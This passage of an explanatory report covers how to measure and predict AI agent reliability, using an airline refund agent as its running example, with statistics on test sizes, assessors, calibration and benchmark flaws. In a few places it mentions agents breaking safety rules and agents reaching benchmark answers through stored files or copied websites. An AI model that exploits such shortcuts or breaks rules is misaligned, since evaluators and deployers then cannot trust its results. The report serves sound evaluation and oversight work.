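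A deployer can avoid the problem by keeping the threshold out of the prompt and having ordinary software compare it with a confidence figure from the model. A stricter threshold then can't lead to more answers. In Moon's tests, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when he had calibrated the confidence figures on the same kind of question. When he calibrated them on general trivia and applied them to questions about people and things of varying obscurity, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. The airline would therefore have to calibrate on its own refund requests, and recalibrate when the mix of requests changes.

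### Assessors and PredictaBoard

An assessor is a separate program that predicts whether a particular AI system will succeed at a particular task before the system attempts it. To build one for the refund agent, the airline would run the agent on several thousand past requests, mark each result, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the text of the request. A new request would go to the assessor first, and to the agent only if the predicted chance of success was high enough. The assessor doesn't use the agent's own estimate of its abilities, so the agent's overconfidence doesn't affect the prediction. However, every new version of the agent may need a new set of marked results.

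Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) created *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for pairs of a model and an assessor. They took the results of 41 models on about 11,000 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects. They turned the text of each question into a list of numbers by four methods and, for each model and method, trained three types of classifier as assessors, which gave 492 pairs.

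Ranking models by assessor score alone would put one that always fails at the top, because its results are completely predictable. The researchers therefore set a tolerable error rate and measure the share of questions that a model and its assessor can accept without exceeding it. A model that is right half the time can score higher on this measure than one that is right two-thirds of the time, if its failures are easier to foresee. The researchers also rescale the Brier score so that an assessor that always predicts the model's average success rate gets zero, which removes the advantage that accurate models have under the ordinary version.

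Most of the assessors did little better than chance, with an AUROC near 0.5, and only a few got near 0.7. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so the leading pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of questions at a 20% error tolerance even if the assessor had little skill. That share fell sharply at 10% and 5%. It was close to zero for every pair at stricter tolerances, and the refund agent needs one under 2%. The assessors did even worse on reasoning puzzles unlike the questions they had trained on, and the pairs that had done best on familiar questions were no longer the best.

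These simple assessors saw only the wording of a question, and Pacchiardi and colleagues presented them as a baseline for others to beat. Wording may be the wrong thing to look at, since "What is the boiling point of water?" and "What is the boiling point of francium?" look almost the same but probably differ in how hard they are to answer correctly.

### Scoring tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, instead describe each task by what it requires. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how much material it contains. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

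For example, in a classic psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look. This question might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and its ratings agreed closely with those of five people on a sample.

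The researchers then ran 15 models on all the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It got 90.5% on a set of school maths problems that demand about 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems that demand 4 or 5. Although both sets are meant to test mathematical reasoning, a model's score on one is little help in predicting its score on the other unless someone has measured the demands of the problems.

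To predict success on a single question, the assessor takes the 19 numbers for that question and returns a probability. It is a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, and the researchers trained one for each model. They tested it on questions from tasks it had seen in training, on tasks it had not seen, and on whole benchmarks it had not seen:

| Test questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
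|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained on the full text of the questions did as well as the scales. It did worse than they did on new tasks, and much worse on new benchmarks. The scales are therefore most useful on work that nobody has tested yet, which is where a deployer most needs them. Even there, an AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one success and one failure, the forecast ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

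An assessor would probably do less well with the refund agent, because the questions in the preprint came from benchmarks of very different difficulty. GPT-4o got 98.8% on one set about everyday dialogues and 27.2% on one about chemistry. An assessor that learned only to tell those two sets apart would already have a respectable AUROC. Refund requests are far more alike, which makes it harder to predict which ones the agent will get wrong. The models tested are also old, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found that on new benchmarks the AUROC dropped by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard questions, and that shortage would be worse with today's models.

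### Hard tasks and bad runs

Predicting failure is more complicated when an agent's results vary between runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every run of the first task and a 90% risk to every run of the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But its AUROC within each task is 0.5, because it doesn't distinguish the runs that fail from those that succeed.

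Published failure predictors for agents often report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, and the researchers suspected that much of this performance came from recognising hard tasks. They collected more than 150,000 recorded runs in which agents had tried the same tasks repeatedly. When they pooled all the runs, as other studies had done, over 99.9% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between runs on different tasks or by different agents. A predictor given only each agent's failure rate on each task, with no data from the run itself, reached an AUROC of 0.945.

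They then compared successful and failed runs of the same task by the same agent. Early in a run, every kind of monitor they tried, including probes of the model's internal state, had an AUROC between 0.50 (chance) and 0.55. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. Stopping doomed runs early saved computing power only when a monitor's AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. With the same budget, deciding in advance which tasks deserved more effort worked better.

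An assessor could predict the failures of the airline's steady agent with an AUROC of 1 by learning to recognise group bookings. For the erratic agent, no forecast based only on the request can do better than 0.5. An inconsistent agent is therefore also hard to predict from outside, so the airline has to rely on checks near the end of the run, such as the program that inspects each payment before it goes to the bank.

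Predicting which tasks are hard is difficult when the tasks are new. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) pooled 415,470 results from 17 agent benchmarks and tried to rank tasks by difficulty without running an agent on them. On unfamiliar material, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was only 0.225, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In *Agent psychometrics* (2026), predictions for coding tasks improved when the predictor was given the existing code, the tests and the correct solution as well as the problem description. In live use nobody has the correct solution yet, so part of that gain would disappear. An assessor for refunds could still use the booking record and the fare rules along with the customer's message.

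### Failures on easy tasks

People tend to assume that a system which solves hard problems will also solve easy ones. If that were true, the airline could set a level of difficulty below which the agent is safe. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions on geography and science, and reformatted information. The researchers used people's expectations to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

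The models made more errors on questions that people find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But they made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. A model of that period might add two 50-digit numbers correctly but get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong.

The study also sorted responses that were not correct into wrong answers and avoidance, which includes refusals, evasions and text that doesn't answer the question. Avoidance was common in the early models and almost vanished in GPT-4, while the share of wrong answers rose. The models did not avoid hard questions much more than easy ones.

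The title makes the result sound worse than it was. Larger models that developers had trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers and were less sensitive to rewording. Much of the avoidance in the early models was text that nobody could read as an answer, rather than caution. Still, users can see at once that such text is useless, but they may not notice a plausible wrong answer. The study left out models with tools or long reasoning, which have since become standard.

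Later tests show that reasoning has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, changed well-known puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Models that solved the originals tended to fail the easy versions, apparently because they repeated memorised solutions. The best models of late 2026 still made occasional errors on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam.

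Extra reasoning can even spoil an answer. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used maths questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which come with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. On the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, switching on reasoning turned a usually correct answer into a usually wrong one 2% to 5% of the time in three model families. The percentages are small partly because the models had few correct answers to lose without reasoning. The gain was far larger than the loss for one of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, which went from 6.5% to over 50% on the whole exam with reasoning. A deployer who switches reasoning on should still rerun the requests that the agent already handled well.

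Park and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy can differ in where reasoning helps. Reasoning closed the gap with students mostly on the hardest questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and slightly more on the easier ones in the older Sonnet 4. These results don't show where the remaining errors are, so a deployer can't use them to decide which questions to withhold from the model.

### How well people predict failures

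If human difficulty is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, people who rely on it will often be wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues review several studies of how well people judge models' abilities. In an online quiz by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, participants did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. Another study found that people overestimate how well a model will do after they have seen it do well at something else, and that the effect was stronger for larger models when the stakes were high. People given a model's reasons for a statement still couldn't reliably tell whether the statement was true.

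Seeing the answer helps only where it is easy to check. In a 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues had participants judge whether models' answers were right. They found safe regions, where the model seldom erred and people seldom missed an error, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check an anagram by counting letters, but few people know from memory which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea.

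Most of these participants were not experts, and they had little experience of the particular model. Airline staff who see the same agent's mistakes every day might do much better, especially if the agent fails in a regular way. To find out, the airline can ask them to mark which requests they expect the agent to get wrong, then calculate the AUROC of their forecasts, of the agent's own confidence and of an assessor on the same requests. A random sample of 200 would contain only about four failures at a 98% success rate, which is too few to compare the three. Adding past failures that the staff have not seen would help, since AUROC does not depend on the proportion of failures in the sample. The airline would still have to check calibration on its normal mix of requests, because calibration does depend on that proportion.

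## How many trials a safety claim needs

The airline allows its refund agent one wrong payment in 10,000 requests. If testers try the agent on 500 requests and find no wrong payments, that is weak evidence that it meets the limit. The pilot agent makes one wrong payment in 1,000 requests, ten times the limit, yet it would make none in a 500-request test about 61% of the time (0.999^500).

### The rule of three

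If an agent fails at each request with probability *p*, and the requests are independent, its chance of handling *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers want to know how high *p* could be if they have seen no failures. By convention, they take the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

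p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the rule of three says we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the rule's use in medicine, where researchers need an upper limit on the risk of a complication that no patient has yet had. The exact formula gives nearly the same numbers. According to *R-BED* (2026), it takes 29 failure-free trials to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

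"95% confidence" here means that an agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower.

For the refund agent, a clean trial is one without the particular failure in question, so a needless handover doesn't spoil a test for wrong payments. The airline's limits require these numbers of clean trials:

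| Kind of failure | Limit | Clean trials needed | Equivalent in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped identity check | 5 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 18 days |
| Wrong payment | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2½ years |

An agent's error rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that makes one wrong payment per 20,000 requests, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 requests without a wrong payment. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%.

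The airline could plan a longer test that allows a few failures. To support the same claim, it would need about 47,000 trials with one wrong payment and about 63,000 with two. It has to choose the length in advance, because if it extends the test after each failure until the results support the claim, an unsafe agent has more than a 5% chance of passing. Some methods let testers stop at any time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses one and puts the number of trials at a small multiple of the usual number.

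Published safety tests are much smaller than this. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 questions each. Seven were large enough for a run with no failures to show a failure rate below 1%, but none was large enough to show a rate below 0.1%. A developer whose model produces no harmful answers to 520 prompts can claim a failure rate below about one in 174, which is useful evidence about common failures but little evidence about rare ones.

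### Repeated runs and related tasks

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task are often not independent. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 26 airline tasks five times. If an agent completed all 130 runs without a failure, the rule would give an upper bound of 2.3% on its failure rate with *n* = 130, but 11% if each task counted as one trial (*n* = 26).

Which figure is right depends on why the agent fails. The airline's steady agent always gets the same result on the same task, so the last four runs add nothing. The erratic agent's runs are independent, so all 130 count. Survey statisticians deal with the cases in between by dividing the number of runs by the design effect:

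design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task, from 0 for the erratic agent to 1 for the steady one.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective number of trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 26 | 10.9% |

The middle rows are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the correlation when exact figures are needed. The correlation can't be estimated from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. The airline has to estimate it from earlier tests that included failures, or assume the worst case and count tasks rather than trials.

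The bound of 2.3% holds for the agent's average failure rate on those 26 tasks if the randomness in each run is independent. But the airline wants to know how often the agent will fail on new requests, and for that it needs more tasks rather than more runs of the same ones.

The choice of unit can change a conclusion even in a careful study. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Counting the same data more finely gives no false alarms in 54 cases and an upper bound of 5.4%. The researchers based their safety claim on the higher bound.

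Developers don't always publish enough to make that choice. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model said that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report did not give the number that were harmful. Kaur points out that nobody can therefore calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users. The same problem arises with adaptive attacks. If an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, they count as a single trial.

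Different tasks can also be related. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) compared a coding agent with and without a tool for searching code. The tool raised the average score on 370 tasks by 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.013 to 0.058. That calculation treated the tasks as independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories and 20 test suites. Jarmak warns that the interval is probably too narrow but does not calculate a wider one.

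If the gains on tasks from the same repository had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect with about eight tasks per repository would widen the interval by roughly 55%. That is enough for the interval to reach zero, so the tool might have made no difference. Researchers often account for this correlation by resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks, as *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) does with 61 tasks from 34 repositories. Jarmak's tasks fall into two overlapping sets of groups, so resampling by repository alone might still leave the interval too narrow.

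Refund requests come in groups too. If 300 passengers on one cancelled flight ask for their money back, the agent applies the same fare rule to the same flight record 300 times. The airline could sample only a few requests from each flight, or count flights as well as requests when it calculates the bound.

### Failure rates too low to test

A bank or an airline can run 30,000 trials, but aircraft makers need failure rates so low that testing alone cannot demonstrate them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. If they tested 10,000 copies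 at once, they would wait 114 years.

Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough, because the most frequent faults show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that when a military command system was tested, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

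They also show that a clean record is weak evidence of future reliability. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only 50%. By the same formula, a refund agent that has handled 30,000 requests without a wrong payment has a 75% chance of handling the next 10,000 without one.

The research organisation RAND applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12½ years to cover that distance. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from cars already in service, such as Waymo's.

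Office work is easier to test than flight control because it involves fewer decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that handles one input a day needs 16 months. The refund agent receives a request about every four minutes, and the airline can test many copies at once. Checking the results is harder to speed up. If staff spent two minutes on each refund, they would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000.

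Other writers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with proposing a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In their 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they denied having done so. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much the developer can spend.

### Earlier experience and simulation

The airline could start from what it already knows. If the previous version of the agent made two wrong payments in 200,000 requests, most people would need fewer than 30,000 trials to trust the next one. Testers can use Bayesian statistics to combine such a prior belief with new results, but the belief has to be strong to make much difference at very low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who tests a system for only 1,000 hours, but wants to claim that it will probably run for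 a million hours without failing, has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

A supplier's record rarely justifies such a belief. If a supplier's last five agents all met their limits, and each success counts as an independent trial, a standard formula gives the next agent a 6/7 (86%) chance of meeting its limits. Even that figure assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no measure of similarity between software projects.

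Simulation can supply more trials. A language model could play 30,000 customers in a copy of the booking system within days. By 2011 fast computers had made very long tests practical for many programs. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the main doubts were now about the test software and whether it could recognise a wrong result.

Simulated customers may also differ from real ones. If no simulated customer asks about a flight that changed its number, the agent could fail at every such request and still pass. More generally, Kaur points out that a test with no failures sets no limit on the failure rate in service unless there is some reason to think that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Two popular collections of harmful prompts differed from 9,089 real messages from chatbot users. This doesn't prove that the collections are unlike real attacks, because most of those messages came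 from ordinary users and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks for comparison.

### Safety arguments and formal proof

A safety argument, or safety case, divides a claim about a system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It can greatly reduce the number of trials. With the separate payment-checking program described earlier, the airline can meet its limit on wrong payments by showing two things:

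- The agent proposes a wrong payment in fewer than one request in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 clean trials.
- The program misses fewer than one wrong payment in ten, which takes 29 deliberately wrong payments, all of them stopped.

Each of these claims has a 5% chance of error. To keep the combined chance of error at 5%, the airline would need about 3,700 trials of the agent and 36 of the program, which together are still only an eighth of the original 30,000.

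The saving depends on the 36 wrong payments resembling those the agent makes in use. If testers invent payments that are obviously too large, the program may stop them all. In use, the agent might pay the wrong amount because a fare record is out of date, and the program might approve the payment after reading the same record. *R-BED* therefore does not assume that safeguards fail independently. Two safeguards that fail 10% and 20% of the time would fail together 2% of the time if their failures were independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anything from 0 to 10%.

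Experiments with duplicate software support this caution. In those cited by Littlewood and Strigini, using programs written by separate teams improved reliability much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Engineers had hoped the programs would fail on different inputs, but some inputs are harder than others, and an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make another fail.

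Formal proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. Engineers describe a program's behaviour mathematically and prove that it has a certain property for every possible input. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines proof with sampling. Sampling alone needs three billion runs without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion. If a proof covers all but a small remainder of the inputs, testers only have to sample that remainder.

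The airline cannot prove that a language model will understand every customer, because no mathematical description exists of what each message means. But it might prove that the checking program never approves a wrong amount on simple tickets, where the fare record fully determines the refund. If simple tickets make up 90% of requests, failures on the other 10% can then be ten times as frequent without exceeding the overall limit. The airline would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, all on complicated tickets.

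A proof applies to the mathematical description, which can be wrong. The proof about simple tickets would be useless on a day when the fare records were out of date. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false in practice. Developers also need to plan for proof from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is manageable only if the design suits it, which is a good reason to put the payment limits in a small separate program.

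### Errors in the test itself

All these calculations assume that testers can tell a success from a failure. In 2025 a team at Amazon found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Some had wrong answers in the answer key and others had ambiguous instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers in such keys that require actions against the airline's written policy from those that depend on data the agent's tools do not return.

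A faulty answer key can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on each of the 50 tasks and gets 95% of them right. If its right answers were marked wrong on all 24 faulty tasks, its recorded success rate would be only 49%, and its calibration error would appear to be 46 percentage points. In practice, not every fault reverses the result. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks. On the sound tasks, accuracy was higher across the board, and calibration was among the measures that improved most. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that is wrongly marked as failing a task every time still counts as consistent.

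Even a much better answer key would make rare failures harder to identify. If 1% of 30,000 answers in the key were wrong and each turned a success into a failure, the airline would see 300 false failures, while an agent exactly at the limit would make about three real wrong payments. Staff could find the real ones by reviewing every recorded failure.

Answer keys that accept wrong behaviour are more dangerous because nobody has a reason to look at a pass. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the grading program passes an agent that does nothing as well as one that correctly refuses. The researchers also ran the official solutions to 66 tasks in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, and 22 failed their own tests, although the fault may lie in the researchers' setup. Before it tests the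 agent, the airline should check for both problems by running a known correct solution, which ought to pass, and an agent that does nothing, which ought to fail wherever the task requires action.

Many teams use a language model to grade results because people are too slow. Such a judge adds its own errors, which high agreement with people can hide. In an example from Jarmak, a judge and a human reviewer agree on 90 of 100 cases, passing 85 and failing five. Of the other ten, each fails five that the other passes. If the reviewer is right, the judge has missed half of the ten failures.

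Missed failures raise the number of trials needed. In the test by Ye and colleagues described earlier, a judge missed 12 of 27 broken safety rules. If the airline's judge missed wrong payments at the same rate, the airline could conclude from 30,000 apparently clean trials only that the true rate of wrong payments was below 1.8 in 10,000. It would need 54,000 such trials to support its original claim. It would also need a sample with many failures in it to estimate the judge's miss rate.

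### What an update does to old evidence

The 30,000 trials apply to one version of the agent. A new model may behave differently on any request, including those the old one handled well. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to the harm it could do. They see running the program for a long time without a failure as the only way to gain confidence in a repair. If the airline changes its agent's instructions after a wrong payment in testing, it should therefore restart the count.

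Old evidence keeps some value if the change is small. Suppose the airline thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has made the agent as bad as the pilot version, with ten wrong payments per 10,000 requests, and a 90% chance that wrong payments are still extremely rare. About 750 trials without a wrong payment would reduce the 10% to 5%. The airline would need many more to rule out a smaller deterioration. The starting figure of 10% is a guess, and for a new model the airline may have no basis for making one.

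Providers don't always announce updates to their models. If a provider offers no stable version, Jarmak advises teams to record when they run each test and to treat later results as possibly coming from a different system.

At 10,000 requests a month, the airline would take three months to collect 30,000 real requests, and its provider might replace the model in that time. The airline is better off keeping a large set of past requests with carefully checked answers, which it can rerun on a new model within a few days. It can also keep the payment-checking program the same when the model changes. The evidence about that program then remains valid, provided the new model's mistakes are of the kinds the program was built to stop.

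## Whether a more capable model is also more reliable

When a provider releases a model with a higher benchmark score, the airline has to decide whether to rebuild its refund agent on it. The higher score is evidence that the new model will complete more requests, but it doesn't measure how much the agent's results vary between runs, how well it handles badly worded messages, or how well its confidence predicts its failures. In tests so far, more accurate models have usually been more reliable too, but the gains have been uneven, and some of the properties that matter most for automation have hardly improved.

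### The Princeton study

The broadest evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, each with one correct answer that the agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code.

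Each model attempted all 191 tasks five times under unchanged conditions, for a total of 955 runs per model. The group then repeated the tests with the rewordings, tool faults and format changes described earlier. They set the temperature to zero on every model that allowed it. At the end of each run, the agent rated its confidence.

Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website.

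The overall change was small, but some dimensions changed much more than others. Consistency barely improved. Agents often failed at a task on one run and solved it on the next, and the time and money they spent varied widely, especially on GAIA. They tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order.

Most models, old and new, handled changed formats and the test's mild tool faults well. They differed much more in how well they handled rewording, and the newest were only modestly better at it. The group find this surprising, since a failed server seems a bigger problem than casual phrasing.

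Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in the Claude models. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models broke far fewer safety rules.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often as consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Models that reason before answering were more reliable than those that don't, though here too reliability improved less than accuracy. Costs varied more between runs on harder GAIA tasks, partly because Gemini and many Claude models take more actions on them.

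### What the current scores show

The Tracker gives each agent a score from 0 to 1 on every measure, combining the two benchmarks. These six agents cover the whole range of accuracy:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Same outcome on repeated runs | Discrimination (AUROC) | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
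| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Across all 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability rise together, with a correlation of about 0.92. The gap that the Princeton group describes is in how much they rise, since ten extra percentage points of accuracy go with an increase of only about 0.026 in overall reliability.

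Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of that small increase in the overall score. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.93, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. The predictability score is based on the Brier error, so it can rise with accuracy even if the agent's confidence gives no better warning of failure. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time. The real agents with those accuracies scored 0.43 and 0.81.

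Rabanser and colleagues take the progress in calibration as a sign that developers have trained for it. Some of it may instead have happened because older models were overconfident and accuracy has since risen to match that confidence. Higher accuracy doesn't improve discrimination in the same way, and the most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

The consistency scores also need care, because an agent can score well by failing at the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent does this and gets 0.80 for repeating its outcomes, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. The lowest score, 0.55, went to an agent that succeeds about half the time, which leaves the most room for results to vary. The small models' good consistency scores are probably due in part to such repeated failures.

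The overall reliability score is a poor way to choose a model. On GAIA alone, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page gives a score of 0.82 both to an agent with 76.2% accuracy and to one with 25.7%.

The better choice depends on how the airline will use the agent. If nobody checks the agent's answers and it can't pass requests to staff, the airline should generally prefer the more accurate agent, provided it stays within the airline's limits on severe failures. If staff can take the doubtful requests, discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, may matter more. Suppose staff handle the 30% of tasks on which an agent is least confident, and the confidence figures for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. The agent that is 80.0% accurate then fails on about 19% of the remaining tasks, and the one that is 74.6% accurate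 fails on about 16%. If staff take only 20% of tasks, the two agents' failure rates are almost equal.

### How far to trust these results

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. If an agent always gets the same result on the same task, a measured accuracy of 80% on 26 tasks has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. A difference in overall reliability such as 0.85 versus 0.87 may well be due to chance.

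The group also ran each benchmark with only one agent design, the software that connects the model to its tools. Another design might have produced a different ranking. The safety results depend on a language model's judgement, and the predictability results depend on the agents' ratings of themselves.

Overall reliability rises slowly partly because it is an average. Most agents score close to 1 for tool faults and changed formats, so even the worst agent has an overall score of 0.69, which leaves less room for improvement than the lowest accuracy score of 17%. It is fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the shortfall in accuracy falls to about a quarter (from 83 points to 20), and the shortfall in reliability falls to about half (from 0.31 to 0.15). Reliability still lags, but by much less than a graph of the raw scores suggests.

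The group have corrected their work since the first preprint in February 2026. Four readers noticed that the original consistency formula gave zero to any task on which one of the five runs differed, so the early figures made agents look less consistent than they were. An audit of the GAIA software showed that agents could reach the correct answers in a file stored next to their task, or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The software also made agents fail every task involving a spreadsheet. After fixing these faults and adding newer models, the group still found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability.

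None of the models in the study is current. The GPT-6 and Claude Fable families came out later, so a deployer choosing between them can't use the study's scores, but can apply its method to the newer models.

### When accuracy is already close to 100%

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, suggests a different conclusion. It used CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to get the code behind a published scientific paper running and report a particular result from it. The researchers corrected errors in the benchmark and removed tasks with shortcuts, leaving 39 tasks on which the best agents score close to 100%. They then ran five agents, built on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five more times each.

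The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed. Nadgir and colleagues point out that five agents is a small sample. All five also use the same software and models from one company.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because consistency has to be high when accuracy is close to 100%, as few failures are left that could vary. By the Princeton formula, an agent that fails at random scores 0.49 for consistency if it succeeds 85% of the time and 0.88 if it succeeds 97% of the time. At 50% accuracy, consistency can be anything from 0 to 1. A deployer can therefore expect the more accurate of two models to be more consistent if both already succeed at nearly everything, but should measure consistency separately if they don't.

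High accuracy did not make the five agents predictable. They succeeded on 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands produced error messages, although the number of errors was unrelated to whether the task succeeded. They apparently treated ordinary debugging as a sign of failure. None was clearly better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures.

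At the airline's threshold of 97.5% confidence, such an agent would hand almost every request to staff, and the airline couldn't use recalibration to find out which 7% of requests to check.

### The same model in different software

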